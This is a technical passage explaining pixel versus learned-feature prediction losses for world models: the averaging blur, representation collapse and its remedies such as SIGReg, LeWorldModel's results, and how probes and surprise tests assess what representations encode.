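The training step in the first section compared the predicted representation vector with the one the encoder computed from the next frame. A model can instead predict the frame itself. This choice determines which mistakes raise the loss, and therefore what the network has to learn to lower it.

Most world models predict something people can look at. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sorts 163 of them into families. A hundred generate the future piece by piece or by diffusion, and only five are JEPAs, which predict learned features. The survey focused on models that could replace simulators, which favours those that produce pictures, so it probably understates the interest in feature prediction.

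### The pixel loss and why it blurs

Let a frame consist of $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1. The network receives the past frames and the action and outputs a complete predicted frame $\hat o_{t+1}$. The simplest pixel loss is the mean squared error:

$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat o_{t+1,i} - o_{t+1,i}\right)^2$$

A model that predicts pixels usually has an encoder, and a decoder that turns the predicted representation back into an image. The target comes straight from the camera, so the encoder can't change it.

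Squared error causes trouble when more than one future is possible. If a pixel's next value $o$ has mean $\mu$, the expected error of a guess $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}(x-o)^2 = (x-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(o)$$

Only the first term depends on the guess, and it is zero at $x=\mu$. The best prediction is therefore the pixel-by-pixel average of the possible futures, even if that average is an image that could never occur.

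Take a white disc on a black table that is equally likely to move left or right, and measure the error in disc-sized areas:

| Predicted frame | Error if it goes left | Error if it goes right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc on the left | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| No disc | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half-bright disc on both sides | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Predicting one realistic future scores no better than leaving the disc out, and predicting a pair of ghost discs scores better than either. *Explorative Modeling* (Gladstone, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a network trained to directly predict pictures of dogs outputs a brown blur, the average of thousands of dogs. Giving the predictor the action removes the uncertainty about the disc, but not about other things in the scene that move by themselves.

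The remedy is to model the probabilities of different futures instead of a single best guess. Token-based models first convert each frame into a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, roughly as a mosaic uses a fixed set of tiles. The network then outputs a probability for every possible token, one position at a time:

$$L_{\text{token}} = -\sum_k \log p\left(q_k \mid q_1,\dots,q_{k-1},\ \text{past},\ a_t\right)$$

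Here $q_k$ is the actual token at position $k$. To generate a frame, the program samples each token from these probabilities. The first token that contains part of the disc determines which way the disc went, and later tokens depend on that one, so the disc appears whole and only once.

Diffusion models reach the same end by removing noise. During training, the program adds random noise $\varepsilon$ of strength $\sigma$ to the real next frame, and a network $D$ has to recover the clean version:

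$$L_{\text{diffusion}} = \mathbb{E}\left\lVert D(o_{t+1} + \sigma\varepsilon,\ \sigma,\ \text{past},\ a_t) - o_{t+1}\right\rVert^2$$

$D$ is still trained with squared error, so it still outputs an average, but only over the futures that fit the noisy frame. Under heavy noise both directions fit, and the output is the pair of ghosts. When the noise is light enough that the disc is faintly visible on one side, the average includes only futures with the disc on that side. Generation starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Random variation in the early steps tips the picture towards one side, and the later steps sharpen it.

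A sharp prediction can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues list common failures, including objects that appear or vanish without cause and collisions that defy physics. They attribute these to the models learning which images tend to follow which, rather than the physical laws behind them.

### Why a small object costs little

A second weakness of the pixel loss is that it gives small objects little weight, even when their motion is fully predictable. Suppose a 20-by-20-pixel ball moves across a 224-by-224 frame. The ball covers 400 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.8%. If it differs from its background by the full brightness range, a model that leaves it out has a loss of only 0.008. A slight lighting error that puts every pixel's brightness off by 0.09 produces about the same loss, because $0.09^2 \approx 0.008$.

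Drawing the ball in the wrong place gives a loss of 0.016, twice the loss from leaving it out, because the model then gets both places wrong. Drawing it in one place therefore lowers the expected loss only if the model is right more than half the time. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of ten positions, the best prediction is ten copies at a tenth of the brightness, which lowers the loss from 0.0080, the loss with no ball drawn, to 0.0072. Learning where the ball might be can therefore reduce the model's loss by at most 0.0008.

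Modelling a distribution removes the blur but not this imbalance, because the ball still occupies only a few pixels or tokens. *OpenWAM*, a framework for robot models that predict both video and actions, suggests how much can depend on a small part of the error. Adding training data on what different actions lead to from the same state reduced the error in the predicted colours by 34.5% and raised the model's success at identifying the right outcome among 16 from 21.1% to 71.3%.

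### The feature loss and its trivial solution

Feature prediction replaces the camera's frame with the encoder's description of it:

$$L_{\text{feature}} = \left\lVert \mathrm{pred}_\phi(\mathrm{enc}_\theta(o_t), a_t) - \mathrm{enc}_\theta(o_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2$$

When the model predicts learned features, the encoder produces both the input to the prediction and its target. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) uses the example of a car with its wheels hidden. To predict the representation of the wheels from the bonnet, the model needs the bonnet's encoding to include the information that the object is a car. The encoder also lowers the loss by leaving unpredictable details, such as random texture, out of the target. Two pictures of the same object can differ in hundreds of pixels because of lighting or image compression, and a feature loss, unlike a pixel loss, doesn't have to count all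 those differences.

When a model predicts learned features, an object's size also no longer determines its share of the loss, because the encoder can use as many numbers for a ball as for a wall. But the encoder can leave an object out entirely, as in the Pong experiment by Karmann and colleagues, where it encoded the scoreboard but not the ball.

Squared error leads both pixel and feature models to average over possible futures. If the disc may go left or right, a pixel model must still output a frame, so it predicts a blur of the two outcomes. A feature model can eliminate the error by no longer representing the disc's position.

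If training halves every number in the representation and adjusts the predictor to match, the loss falls to a quarter of its value, although the model has learned nothing. Training can repeat this step indefinitely, so the loss by itself keeps pushing the representation towards collapse, where every input maps to the same point.

Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *JEDI*, derive a version of the problem in terms of information. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be successive frames and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ their representations. Apart from correction terms, the negative of the loss is at most

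$$I(Z_1;Z_2) - I(X_1;Z_1) - I(X_2;Z_2)$$

The first term measures the information the two representations share, and the others subtract the information each retains about its own frame. Unpredictable detail disappears because it adds to the subtracted terms but not to the first. But two representations can't share more information than either contains, so the expression's maximum is zero, which a constant representation reaches because it contains no information.

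### Five ways to prevent collapse

**Contrastive negatives.** The predictor's output has to match the true next representation $z^+$ better than it matches a set of wrong ones, called negatives. Morris (2022), in *Demystifying Noise Contrastive Estimation*, explains the usual form, InfoNCE. With a similarity score $s$ and $N$ candidates, the loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s(\hat z,\,z^+)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(\hat z,\,z_j)}}$$

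Under a contrastive loss, a constant encoder gives all $N$ candidates the same score, so its loss is $\log N$, the same as choosing at random. With 128 candidates that is 4.85, and an encoder can do better only by telling frames apart. According to *Representation Learning via Non-Contrastive Mutual Information* (Dai, 2025), contrastive methods compare every example with every other, which makes training noisy unless the batches are large. The choice of negatives also determines what the encoder learns. In Stooke and colleagues' Breakout agent, for example, the encoder could tell frames apart using only the paddle.

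**A slow target encoder.** A second copy of the encoder, with weights $\bar\theta$, computes the target. Training adjusts only the first copy, and the second follows it as a moving average:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\,\bar\theta + (1-m)\,\theta$$

With $m = 0.999$, the second copy takes about 700 steps to close half the gap to the first. Training also blocks gradients through the target, so it can't lower the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. *SurgWorld* (2026), a model for surgical video, uses this recipe to predict hidden parts of a clip, but its loss uses absolute differences instead of squared ones.

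The recipe makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a constant output still gives a perfect loss and the slow copy can drift to a constant too. In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, a Push-T encoder with a slow copy but no other safeguard collapsed within 10,000 steps, even as the loss kept improving. This model can minimise its loss by giving every patch of a frame the same vector, though that vector may still differ between frames. A test of whether different frames get different vectors could therefore miss the collapse. Maes and colleagues add that the recipe doesn't in general minimise any well-defined quantity.

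**Variance and covariance penalties.** A direct approach is to penalise the symptoms. For a representation with $d$ components, the variance penalty is

$$L_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\left(0,\ 1-\mathrm{std}(z_j)\right)$$

The first penalty is zero once every component varies enough across the batch. An encoder could satisfy it by writing the disc's horizontal position into all 192 components, so a second penalty discourages correlations between components. PLDM, the prediction method of Sobal and colleagues, builds on these two penalties, and its loss has seven terms and six adjustable weights. Maes and colleagues tried 256 settings of those weights on Push-T, and the best one switched off two terms.

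**A frozen encoder.** DINO-WM uses a frozen encoder, DINOv2, which was pretrained on 142 million images, and trains only the predictor. The loss is the same squared distance, but the target for each image stays fixed during training, as it does in pixel prediction. The drawback is that the agent is limited to what DINOv2 represents. DINO-WM also keeps a separate vector for each image patch, which makes planning slow.

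**SIGReg.** The most recent of the five methods specifies the whole distribution of the representations. *LeJEPA* (2025), which introduced it, proves that a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions gives the lowest worst-case error on later tasks, which makes it a natural target when nobody knows the task yet. Testing a distribution in 192 dimensions directly is hard, so SIGReg tests it one direction at a time:

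1. Choose a random direction, and project all representations in the batch onto it. Each becomes a single number $h_n$.
2. Compute the average of $e^{ith_n}$ over the batch for a range of values of $t$. This function of $t$, the characteristic function, is a fingerprint of the distribution.
3. Compare it with the fingerprint of a standard bell curve, $e^{-t^2/2}$, and add up the squared differences, with weights $w(t)$:

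$$T = \int w(t)\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{ith_n} - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 dt$$

4. Average $T$ over many random directions.

If the projections onto all directions are standard bell curves, the whole distribution must be the target Gaussian. Two simple cases show what the test detects:

| Values of $h$ | Fingerprint at $t=1$ | Fingerprint at $t=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bell curve (the target) | 0.61 | 0.14 |
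| All zero (collapse) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half at −1, half at +1 | 0.54 | −0.42 |

The values in the last row have mean 0 and variance 1, so the variance penalty is zero, but SIGReg still measures a large difference at $t=2$.

In practice, Das and Chaudhari (2026) found in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, trained representations only partly match the Gaussian target. Part of the reason may be that a random direction mixes all the components, and a sum of many independent numbers looks like a bell curve whatever the individual numbers look like. They also argue that the target is too strict, because it requires a vector's length to be independent of its direction, while the part of LeJEPA's loss that pulls related representations together links the two. Their replacement without this requirement reached the same accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection in 4.7 times fewer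 passes through the data.

That evidence comes from still images, but results from world models support the same conclusion. *GOLeWM* (2026) describes Sub-JEPA, which applies the Gaussian test only within smaller random subspaces. The original Sub-JEPA work reported better planning, although the representations used fewer independent directions.

A well-spread representation can still be useless. *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) repeated the previous section's fixed-background experiment on a simulated robot scene, with noise that stayed the same within each episode. LeWorldModel learned nothing about how the scene changes, despite SIGReg. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) reports a more gradual version of this failure, in which penalties kept different scenes apart but the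 representation lost information about change over time as training went on.

### LeWorldModel in full

Maes and colleagues released LeWorldModel in March 2026 to show that a JEPA could learn from pixels with a simple loss. It has only two terms:

$$L = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

$Z$ is the batch of representations, and SIGReg uses 1,024 random directions. Training uses no slowly updated copy of the encoder and blocks no gradients, so both sides of the prediction error train the encoder.

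The encoder is a small vision transformer with about 5 million parameters that splits each frame into 14-by-14-pixel patches and summarises them in a single vector. Its last layer normalises that vector, which interferes with SIGReg, so a small projection layer follows it. The predictor is a transformer with about 10 million parameters, and the action modifies each of its layers. Training makes ten passes through the data in batches of 128 four-frame clips, which takes a few hours on one graphics card.

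The next table gives success rates on Push-T, with the variation between training runs. The middle rows each change one thing about LeWorldModel.

| Model | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 96.0 ± 2.8 |
| No dropout in the predictor | 78.0 ± 6.5 |
| Smaller predictor | 80.7 ± 6.5 |
| Larger predictor | 86.7 ± 3.1 |
| Added pixel-reconstruction loss | 86.0 ± 7.5 |
| DINO-WM | 92.0 ± 1.6 |
| PLDM | 78.0 ± 5.0 |

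LeWorldModel's lead over DINO-WM is only two episodes out of 50, so the two perform about equally well. Its lead over PLDM is much larger, but it shouldn't all be attributed to the simpler loss. Without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the predictor during training, LeWorldModel scores the same as PLDM. The lead also depends on the planner. When Maes and colleagues replaced random search with a gradient-based planner, LeWorldModel scored 84% and PLDM 80%.

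The simpler loss is easier to tune because only $\lambda$ needs adjusting, and the success rate stays above 80% for values from 0.01 to 0.2. At 0.5 the rate drops sharply because the term that pushes features toward a Gaussian distribution outweighs the prediction term.

Results on the other environments are mixed. DINO-WM does slightly better than LeWorldModel on OGBench-Cube, perhaps because a three-dimensional scene is harder to learn from scratch. Both DINO-WM and PLDM also beat LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, even though it is the simplest environment. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg is the cause, because it is difficult to make embeddings match a 192-dimensional Gaussian when only the dot's two coordinates vary.

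They also offer evidence against the simplest form of that explanation. A probe recovers the dot's position from LeWorldModel about as well as from PLDM, which shows that the information is there, so they suggest that the problem lies in the dynamics model or the planner instead. The two explanations may be compatible. A linear probe can use only the few directions that encode position, but the planning cost sums squared differences over all 192 components. If the encoder fills the spare components with complicated functions of the dot's position to satisfy SIGReg, the distances can be a poor guide for planning even though the probe still works, but nobody has tested this directly.

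### The case for pixels

A pixel model's encoder can't make the task easier by changing the target. So if one model has a lower pixel loss than another on the same frames, its predictions are closer to what the camera recorded. Each feature model measures error in features it learned itself, so comparing the losses of two feature models means little.

Pixel targets also retain details whose use nobody foresaw. In Pendharkar's experiment, reconstruction kept the unpredictable patch, while the JEPA lost it. LeWorldModel shows a milder loss of detail. Maes and colleagues found that its decoded rollouts preserve how the cube moves but not the exact angle of the robot's gripper, which would matter for a task such as inserting a key. The advantage of pixels is limited, though, because a model predicting them could still drop the small ball with almost no increase in its prediction loss.

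Predicted video is also a convenient interface between parts of a system. In one test, *OpenWAM* adapted only the video predictor to new robot tasks and left the network that turns video into actions unchanged. The robot succeeded 94.0% of the time on four tasks, compared with 93.0% for a policy trained specially for each one. This worked only because the action network had learned from varied outcomes as well as demonstrations; a version that learned from demonstrations alone succeeded 44.5% of the time.

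### The case for features

Predicting learned features instead of pixels lets a model skip work that doesn't help the agent. Adding a reconstruction loss lowered LeWorldModel's Push-T score by ten points, and Maes and colleagues suspect that the loss made the encoder use capacity for visual detail. Scores varied enough between runs that the true drop could be smaller.

Predicting learned features should help most when appearances change. *CSWAM* (Xu, 2026) added features from V-JEPA 2.1, a model trained by feature prediction on video, to a robot model built on reconstruction. When trained in tidy simulated scenes and tested in scenes with randomised appearances, the new model succeeded 45.18% of the time, compared with 10.16% for the original. In trials on real robots under unfamiliar conditions, success rose from 27.5% to 70.0%. The new model also received past frames, which the original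 did not, so the features may not account for all of the improvement.

The other argument for predicting features is speed. A planner may run thousands of rollouts for a single decision, so the size of each prediction strongly affects planning time. LeWorldModel plans up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM and finishes a plan in under a second. Both predict features, but DINO-WM represents a frame with about 200 times as many vectors. PLDM, which is as compact as LeWorldModel, plans about as fast. The speed comes from the small representation, which feature prediction makes possible because the model doesn't have to reconstruct a convincing picture from 192 numbers.

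*JEDI* provides a cleaner comparison with pixel prediction. It compares its model with DIAMOND, a diffusion model that generates frames directly and also has 13.5 million parameters. JEDI predicts 1,024 numbers per step, while DIAMOND predicts 12,288. JEDI also generates steps more than three times as fast, with 43% less memory. A training run on an Atari game takes 38 hours, compared with 98 for DIAMOND.

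Giving a planner better candidate plans can save as much time as making its predictions smaller. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains one model to predict the next representation and to propose actions, so the planner evaluates plausible plans instead of random ones. The model plans 32.3 times as fast as earlier JEPAs, and success on tasks involving contact rises from 28.6% to 89.7%.

### Learning features through a generative loss

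Feature models usually predict a single future, and generative models usually predict either pixels or features that were fixed beforehand. Several recent systems combine the strengths of both by training the encoder with a loss that allows for many futures.

JEDI, for example, adds noise to the next frame's representation and trains a network to remove it using the last few representations and actions. The gradient flows back into the encoder through those past representations, so the encoder learns to keep whatever helps predict the future. To discourage collapse, the target passes no gradient and the encoder learns at 0.3 times the speed of the rest of the model. Because the network learns a distribution, it no longer has to predict an average that matches no real state when an event is uncertain.

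Lim and colleagues varied JEDI's design on five Atari games. Replacing denoising with ordinary squared error made the agent worse. Stopping the denoising loss from training the encoder made it worse still, and an encoder trained separately on reconstruction did worst. Adding a decoder lowered performance slightly. This is good evidence that the generative loss shapes useful features, but JEDI's reward prediction also trains the encoder. DIAMOND, which uses pixel diffusion, remains competitive with JEDI, with a similar average score across the Atari games and better scores on some of them.

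Other hybrids keep some reconstruction to prevent collapse. *Latent-Foresight* (2026) trains its encoder and a generative predictor together, and requires a decoder to reconstruct the input from the representation. It applies the same requirement to predicted representations, so a constant representation would fail both requirements. For still images, *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* (Wetzstein, 2026) derives features from a generative model by comparing the model's predictions under different conditions. This avoided collapsed dimensions and missing features in cases where LeJEPA failed.

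*Denoising Predictive Coding* (Kwak, December 2026) extended the idea to real-world recordings by turning a video generator into a JEPA. The loss is the error in denoising future representations given past ones, and it trains the high-level representation and the predictor together. On real driving and navigation data, this method beat both a frozen representation and a predictor that makes a single guess, so learning the features and modelling several futures each seem to help. A robot version, trained from scratch on 4,500 hours of data, performs about as well as recent robot models with far more parameters. It also learns to choose actions, so its success can't be credited to the prediction loss alone.

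## What prediction-trained representations contain, and what counts as useful

Whether a representation is useful depends on what it is for, and researchers test for at least four kinds of usefulness. The table uses the block's angle in Push-T as the example.

| The angle is | if |
|---|---|
| decodable | some trained probe, however complex, can recover it from the representation |
| linearly decodable | a weighted sum of the representation's numbers is enough to recover it |
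| robust | the probe still works when the frame is noisy or partly covered |
| usable for planning | a planner that works with the representation can turn the block to the right angle |

The other three tests all require the angle to be decodable, because nothing can use information that isn't there, but a decodable angle can still fail them.

### What probes recover in Push-T

Maes and colleagues probed three world models on Push-T: LeWorldModel and PLDM, which learn their encoders from scratch, and DINO-WM, which uses a frozen one. For each quantity, they trained a linear probe and a small neural network probe. The linear probe computes $\hat y = Wz + b$, and training adjusts only the weights $W$ and the offset $b$. The table gives the correlation between each probe's outputs and the true values, where 1 is perfect.

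| Quantity | Probe | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc position | linear | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| Disc position | network | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Block position | linear | 0.986 | 0.938 | 0.997 |
| Block position | network | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Block angle | linear | 0.902 | 0.745 | 0.979 |
| Block angle | network | 0.990 | 0.972 | 0.995 |

The network probe recovers nearly the whole layout of the scene from all three models. The linear probe's scores differ between models, mostly on the block's angle. A low linear score for an angle isn't necessarily a fault, because angles wrap around, so 359 degrees is next to 1 degree. A representation can capture this by arranging angles in a circle, but then the angle doesn't vary along a straight line, as a linear probe requires.

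A high correlation can also hide large errors. When a linear probe predicts the disc's position, DINO-WM has the highest correlation of the three models but also the highest squared error, 36 times that of LeWorldModel. This happens when a probe's outputs rise and fall with the true values but have the wrong scale or offset. The network probe makes almost no error on the same features, so they do contain the disc's position.

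Some quantities are largely missing from the representations. On OGBench-Cube, a linear probe recovers the cube's position from LeWorldModel with a correlation of 0.997, but its rotation about the vertical axis with only 0.06. The other two models do little better on rotation. A plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn, so part of its rotation may not be visible in the image. The gripper's rotation is visible, because the network probe recovers it from DINO-WM with a correlation of 0.92. The same probe reaches only 0.21 on LeWorldModel, so LeWorldModel's encoder mostly drops this information. The usual Cube test doesn't penalise the loss, because it measures only the cube's final position.

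Good linear decoding doesn't guarantee good planning either. DINO-WM plans better than LeWorldModel in TwoRoom, even though a linear probe recovers the dot's position less accurately from it (correlation 0.824) than from LeWorldModel (0.996).

### What a probe cannot show

The probe itself may have done the work behind a high score. An encoder only processes the frame, so its output can't contain more information about the angle $y$ than the frame does:

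$$I(y;\, z_t) \le I(y;\, o_t)$$

A probe with enough capacity and enough labelled examples could learn to find the block in the raw pixels, so finding it in an encoder's output doesn't by itself show that the encoder helped. An encoder helps if it makes a quantity easier to extract. Researchers check this by keeping the probe simple or by training the same probe on raw pixels or on the output of an untrained encoder. In the Pong experiment described earlier, this comparison showed that default training had made the ball harder to find.

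*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of probe matters. The researchers froze six video models: three versions of V-JEPA, which predicts the features of hidden parts of a video; two of VideoMAE, which reconstructs the hidden pixels; and LTX-Video, a diffusion model that generates video. They trained a linear probe, a network probe, and an attentive probe, which can compare different places and moments in the clip. One test, adapted from the Minimal Video Pairs benchmark, uses pairs of very similar videos, only one of which is physically plausible. A pair counts as correct only if the probe classifies both videos correctly. The table gives the percentage of pairs correct at each model's best layer.

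| Model | Linear | Network | Attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 43.2 | 71.9 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |

LTX-Video comes first with the linear probe and last with the attentive probe, so the ranking of models by how much physics they contain depends on the probe.

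Punzo and colleagues also retrained the attentive probe on shuffled labels, and V-JEPA's score fell from 95% to 10%. This rules out that the probe succeeds merely by exploiting the benchmark's structure. But the probe may still compute the physics itself, since a large network trained on raw pixels would also fail on shuffled labels. Running the attentive probe on an untrained encoder would be a better check.

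Two further controls tested whether the probes depend on motion. Shuffling the frames lowered the score of V-JEPA's attentive probe on the video pairs by 23 percentage points, and repeating a single frame lowered it by 84. On a second benchmark, IntPhys2, shuffling did not change V-JEPA 2.1's score, so the probe must have relied on something other than the order of events. VideoMAE did best on IntPhys2, with 74% against 66% for V-JEPA 2, but the test set has only 51 scenes, so the lead is about four scenes.

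How much physics a probe finds also depends on the layer it reads. An encoder processes a clip in dozens of successive layers, and the prediction loss normally applies to the output of the last one. Punzo and colleagues probed four depths and found the least physics in the early layers. With the network probe, V-JEPA 2 scored 16% on IntPhys2 a quarter of the way through, which is no better than guessing, and 54% three quarters of the way through. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) finds that information about physics emerges earlier, about a third of the way through. It also reports that V-JEPA 2 detects impossible events best when its predictor works from the middle layers, and suggests that the final layers specialise in the training objective at the expense of information about objects. However, *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*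 (2026) found the highest accuracy at layer 5, with 70.1%, and almost the same accuracy at the first layer, with 69.8%, a difference well within the error. If the middle layers are better, an agent that uses only the final output doesn't use everything its encoder learned.

Even a perfect score from a linear probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. The predictor might base its forecasts on something other than the numbers that encode the angle. To find out, researchers have to intervene, for example by altering those numbers and checking whether the forecasts change, or test the predictor directly.

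### Surprise as a test

One direct test comes from research on infants. Psychologists show a baby a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and measure how long the baby looks at each. For a world model, the counterpart of looking time is the prediction error at the moment of the event:

$$S_t = \lVert \mathrm{pred}_\phi(z_t, a_t) - \mathrm{enc}_\theta(o_{t+1}) \rVert$$

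Researchers call this number surprise. It is essentially the prediction loss for one event instead of an average over many. The test needs no probe or further training, and it uses both the predictor and the encoder.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA, which takes no actions as input, on pairs of videos that differ in one physical event, possible in one video and impossible in the other. The video with the higher prediction error was counted as the impossible one, so guessing would get half the pairs right. V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored only slightly above untrained networks. So did Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, two multimodal language models that are now several generations old. They were asked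 to name the impossible video instead of being scored on prediction error.

The 98% is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the number of past frames that gave the best score for each model and type of event. The comparison between models is fair because they did this for all of them, but the absolute scores are higher than they would be with one fixed setting.

Results for individual types of event are more informative. Garrido and colleagues trained a smaller V-JEPA five times and compared it with 20 untrained networks. On GRASP, it scored 98% on whether objects have support and 71% on whether objects continue to exist out of sight, compared with 58% and 54% for the untrained networks. On collisions, solidity and constant colour, it did not do significantly better than the untrained networks. The failure on collisions matters most for a task like Push-T. Garrido and colleagues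 suspect that the model's frame rate is too low to capture precise interactions. A model trained on only 128 hours of video already did better than chance on IntPhys.

Maes and colleagues ran a similar test on LeWorldModel. Halfway through a recording, they either moved objects to random positions or changed an object's colour. Moving the objects raised prediction error significantly in Push-T, TwoRoom and OGBench-Cube, while changing the colour raised it less, and not significantly.

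They interpret this as greater sensitivity to physics than to appearance. But a block that changes colour is just as impossible in Push-T as one that jumps across the table. The weak response to the colour change means that colour hardly affects the representation. Object colours never change within a recording, so encoding such changes wouldn't have helped the encoder to predict. The test can't detect a change in a property that the encoder omits, because both versions of the event get the same vector and therefore the same error.

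The test on moved objects is also fairly easy to pass. If the encoder records positions, a predictor that returned the last representation unchanged would produce a large error when objects jump, without modeling anything about pushing.

Failing the test doesn't prove much either. On OGBench-Cube, DINO-WM's error didn't rise significantly for either change, yet it planned slightly better than the other models. VideoMAEv2 scored close to chance in the test by Garrido and colleagues, but Punzo and colleagues decoded plausibility well from VideoMAE models. The benchmarks differ and only the probes had labels, but the results may also differ partly because a pixel loss gives small objects little weight, even when the encoder has tracked them.

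### Stable features can still be useless

In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) tested how well representations hold up under conditions that real robots face, such as a dirty camera or a blocked view. They compared four frozen public encoders of about 300 million parameters each: V-JEPA 2.1, V-JEPA 2, VideoMAEv2, and VideoPrism, a Google model trained to match videos to captions and to predict hidden parts of videos. They trained an identical attentive probe on each encoder to recognise 174 actions in the Something-Something v2 videos, such as pushing an object from left to right.

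They ran five tests:

- **Telling actions apart.** With a linear probe on averaged features, both V-JEPA encoders separated 30 action classes better than the other two encoders.
- **Damaged images.** The researchers added noise, snow, blur and other corruptions. V-JEPA 2.1 was the most accurate at every level of damage and lost accuracy most slowly.
- **Pretended actions.** In some clips a person only pretends to pick something up or pour something out. V-JEPA beat VideoMAEv2 on almost every class, and by the widest margin where the only clue was missing contact. One might have expected a pixel model to do better with such small details.
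- **Hidden regions.** The researchers covered part of the picture, froze some frames or blanked out random blocks of the video. V-JEPA 2.1 was again the most accurate throughout.
- **Reversed video.** An encoder that represents the direction of time should turn "pushing" into "pulling" when a clip runs backwards. In a second collection, of kitchen videos, 77% of V-JEPA 2's changed answers were the opposite action, compared with 61% for VideoMAEv2 and 43% for VideoPrism.

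When half of the blocks in a clip were blanked out, VideoPrism's features still had a cosine similarity above 0.98 to those of the intact clip. It was the most stable encoder by that measure, but probe accuracy fell to 2.7%. V-JEPA 2.1's features shifted much more, and probe accuracy was still 46.1%.

A small calculation shows how this is possible. Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point in the same direction. Suppose the representation of every video consists of a shared part of length 10 and, at right angles to it, a part of length 1 that depends on the action. Now replace the action part with an unrelated one, at right angles to the original. The similarity between the old vector and the new one is

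$$\frac{10^2 + 0}{10^2 + 1^2} = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.99$$

The similarity is almost perfect even though all the information about the action is gone. VideoPrism's features may well have this structure, because even pure noise gave a similarity above 0.77.

VideoPrism's probe was already poor on a similar set of intact clips, with an accuracy of 20.6%, compared with 63.6% for V-JEPA 2.1. Its 2.7% is therefore roughly an eighth of its accuracy on intact clips, while V-JEPA 2.1 kept almost three quarters. The kitchen videos showed the same pattern, with 4.2% for VideoPrism and 61.1% for V-JEPA 2.1.

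### The same planner on four encoders

Alrasheed and colleagues then tested whether an agent can act on these representations. They attached a new predictor of the same design to each frozen encoder and trained it on two simulated robot tasks, opening a drawer and closing a door. They used the same sampling planner throughout. To test robustness, they added noise or snow to the camera image or blanked out blocks of it. They also tried opening a window, a task that no predictor had trained on. Before any planning, they used a linear probe to measure how precisely each encoder represents the object's position. The last three columns give planning success in percent.

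| Encoder | Position error (mm) | Clear view | Disturbed view | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 11.4 | 98.3 | 46.1 | 87.5 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 9.8 | 96.7 | 22.2 | 85.0 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 18.3 | 35.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| VideoPrism | 20.8 | 31.7 | 6.7 | 12.5 |

A linear probe can locate the object to within about two centimetres in all four representations, compared with more than eight centimetres from raw pixels. Yet planning almost always succeeds with two of them and mostly fails with the others. The extra centimetre of precision can't fully explain this difference, although it might matter when the gripper has to catch a drawer handle. VideoMAEv2 succeeded in 14 out of 30 attempts on the drawer but only 7 on the door, which tolerates more error. After five predicted steps, the position errors of V-JEPA 2.1 and VideoMAEv2 were also close, at 19 and 22 millimetres.

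To check that the learned predictor was responsible for the planner's success, the researchers replaced it with one that had random weights. With V-JEPA 2 and a clear view, success at opening the drawer fell from 30 out of 30 to none, but success at closing the door only fell from 28 to 27. The planner could close the door just by choosing actions whose results looked more like the goal, so the door successes, about half of V-JEPA 2's clear-view score, are not evidence of a good world model. In snow, V-JEPA 2.1 closed the door 28 times out of 30 with the trained predictor and never with the random one, but it never opened the drawer.

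Alrasheed and colleagues attribute the split to the training objective, but the public models they compared also differ in training videos, image resolution, clip length and the number of vectors used to represent each frame (576 for V-JEPA 2.1, 256 or fewer for the others). The planner also followed intermediate pictures from an expert's demonstration, which is easier than working from a single goal picture. The researchers say their results are consistent with an effect of the objective and don't claim to have isolated it.

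One comparison rules out the amount of training data as a rival explanation, at least for recognising actions. The original V-JEPA was trained on one eleventh as many clips as V-JEPA 2 and scored about the same on Something-Something v2, 70.3% against 70.1%. The planning test did not include the original V-JEPA.

VideoPrism's low scores are harder to accept. Its accuracy on intact clips from the full test set was 29.9%, while Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction*, list 68.5% for a billion-parameter version on the same collection. The corresponding figures for VideoMAEv2 are 51.8% and 61.2%. A larger model should do better, but a 39-point gap suggests that the shared probe or the video preparation didn't suit VideoPrism. Alrasheed and colleagues could check only their V-JEPA set-up against a published score.

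### Generated frames can teach good features too

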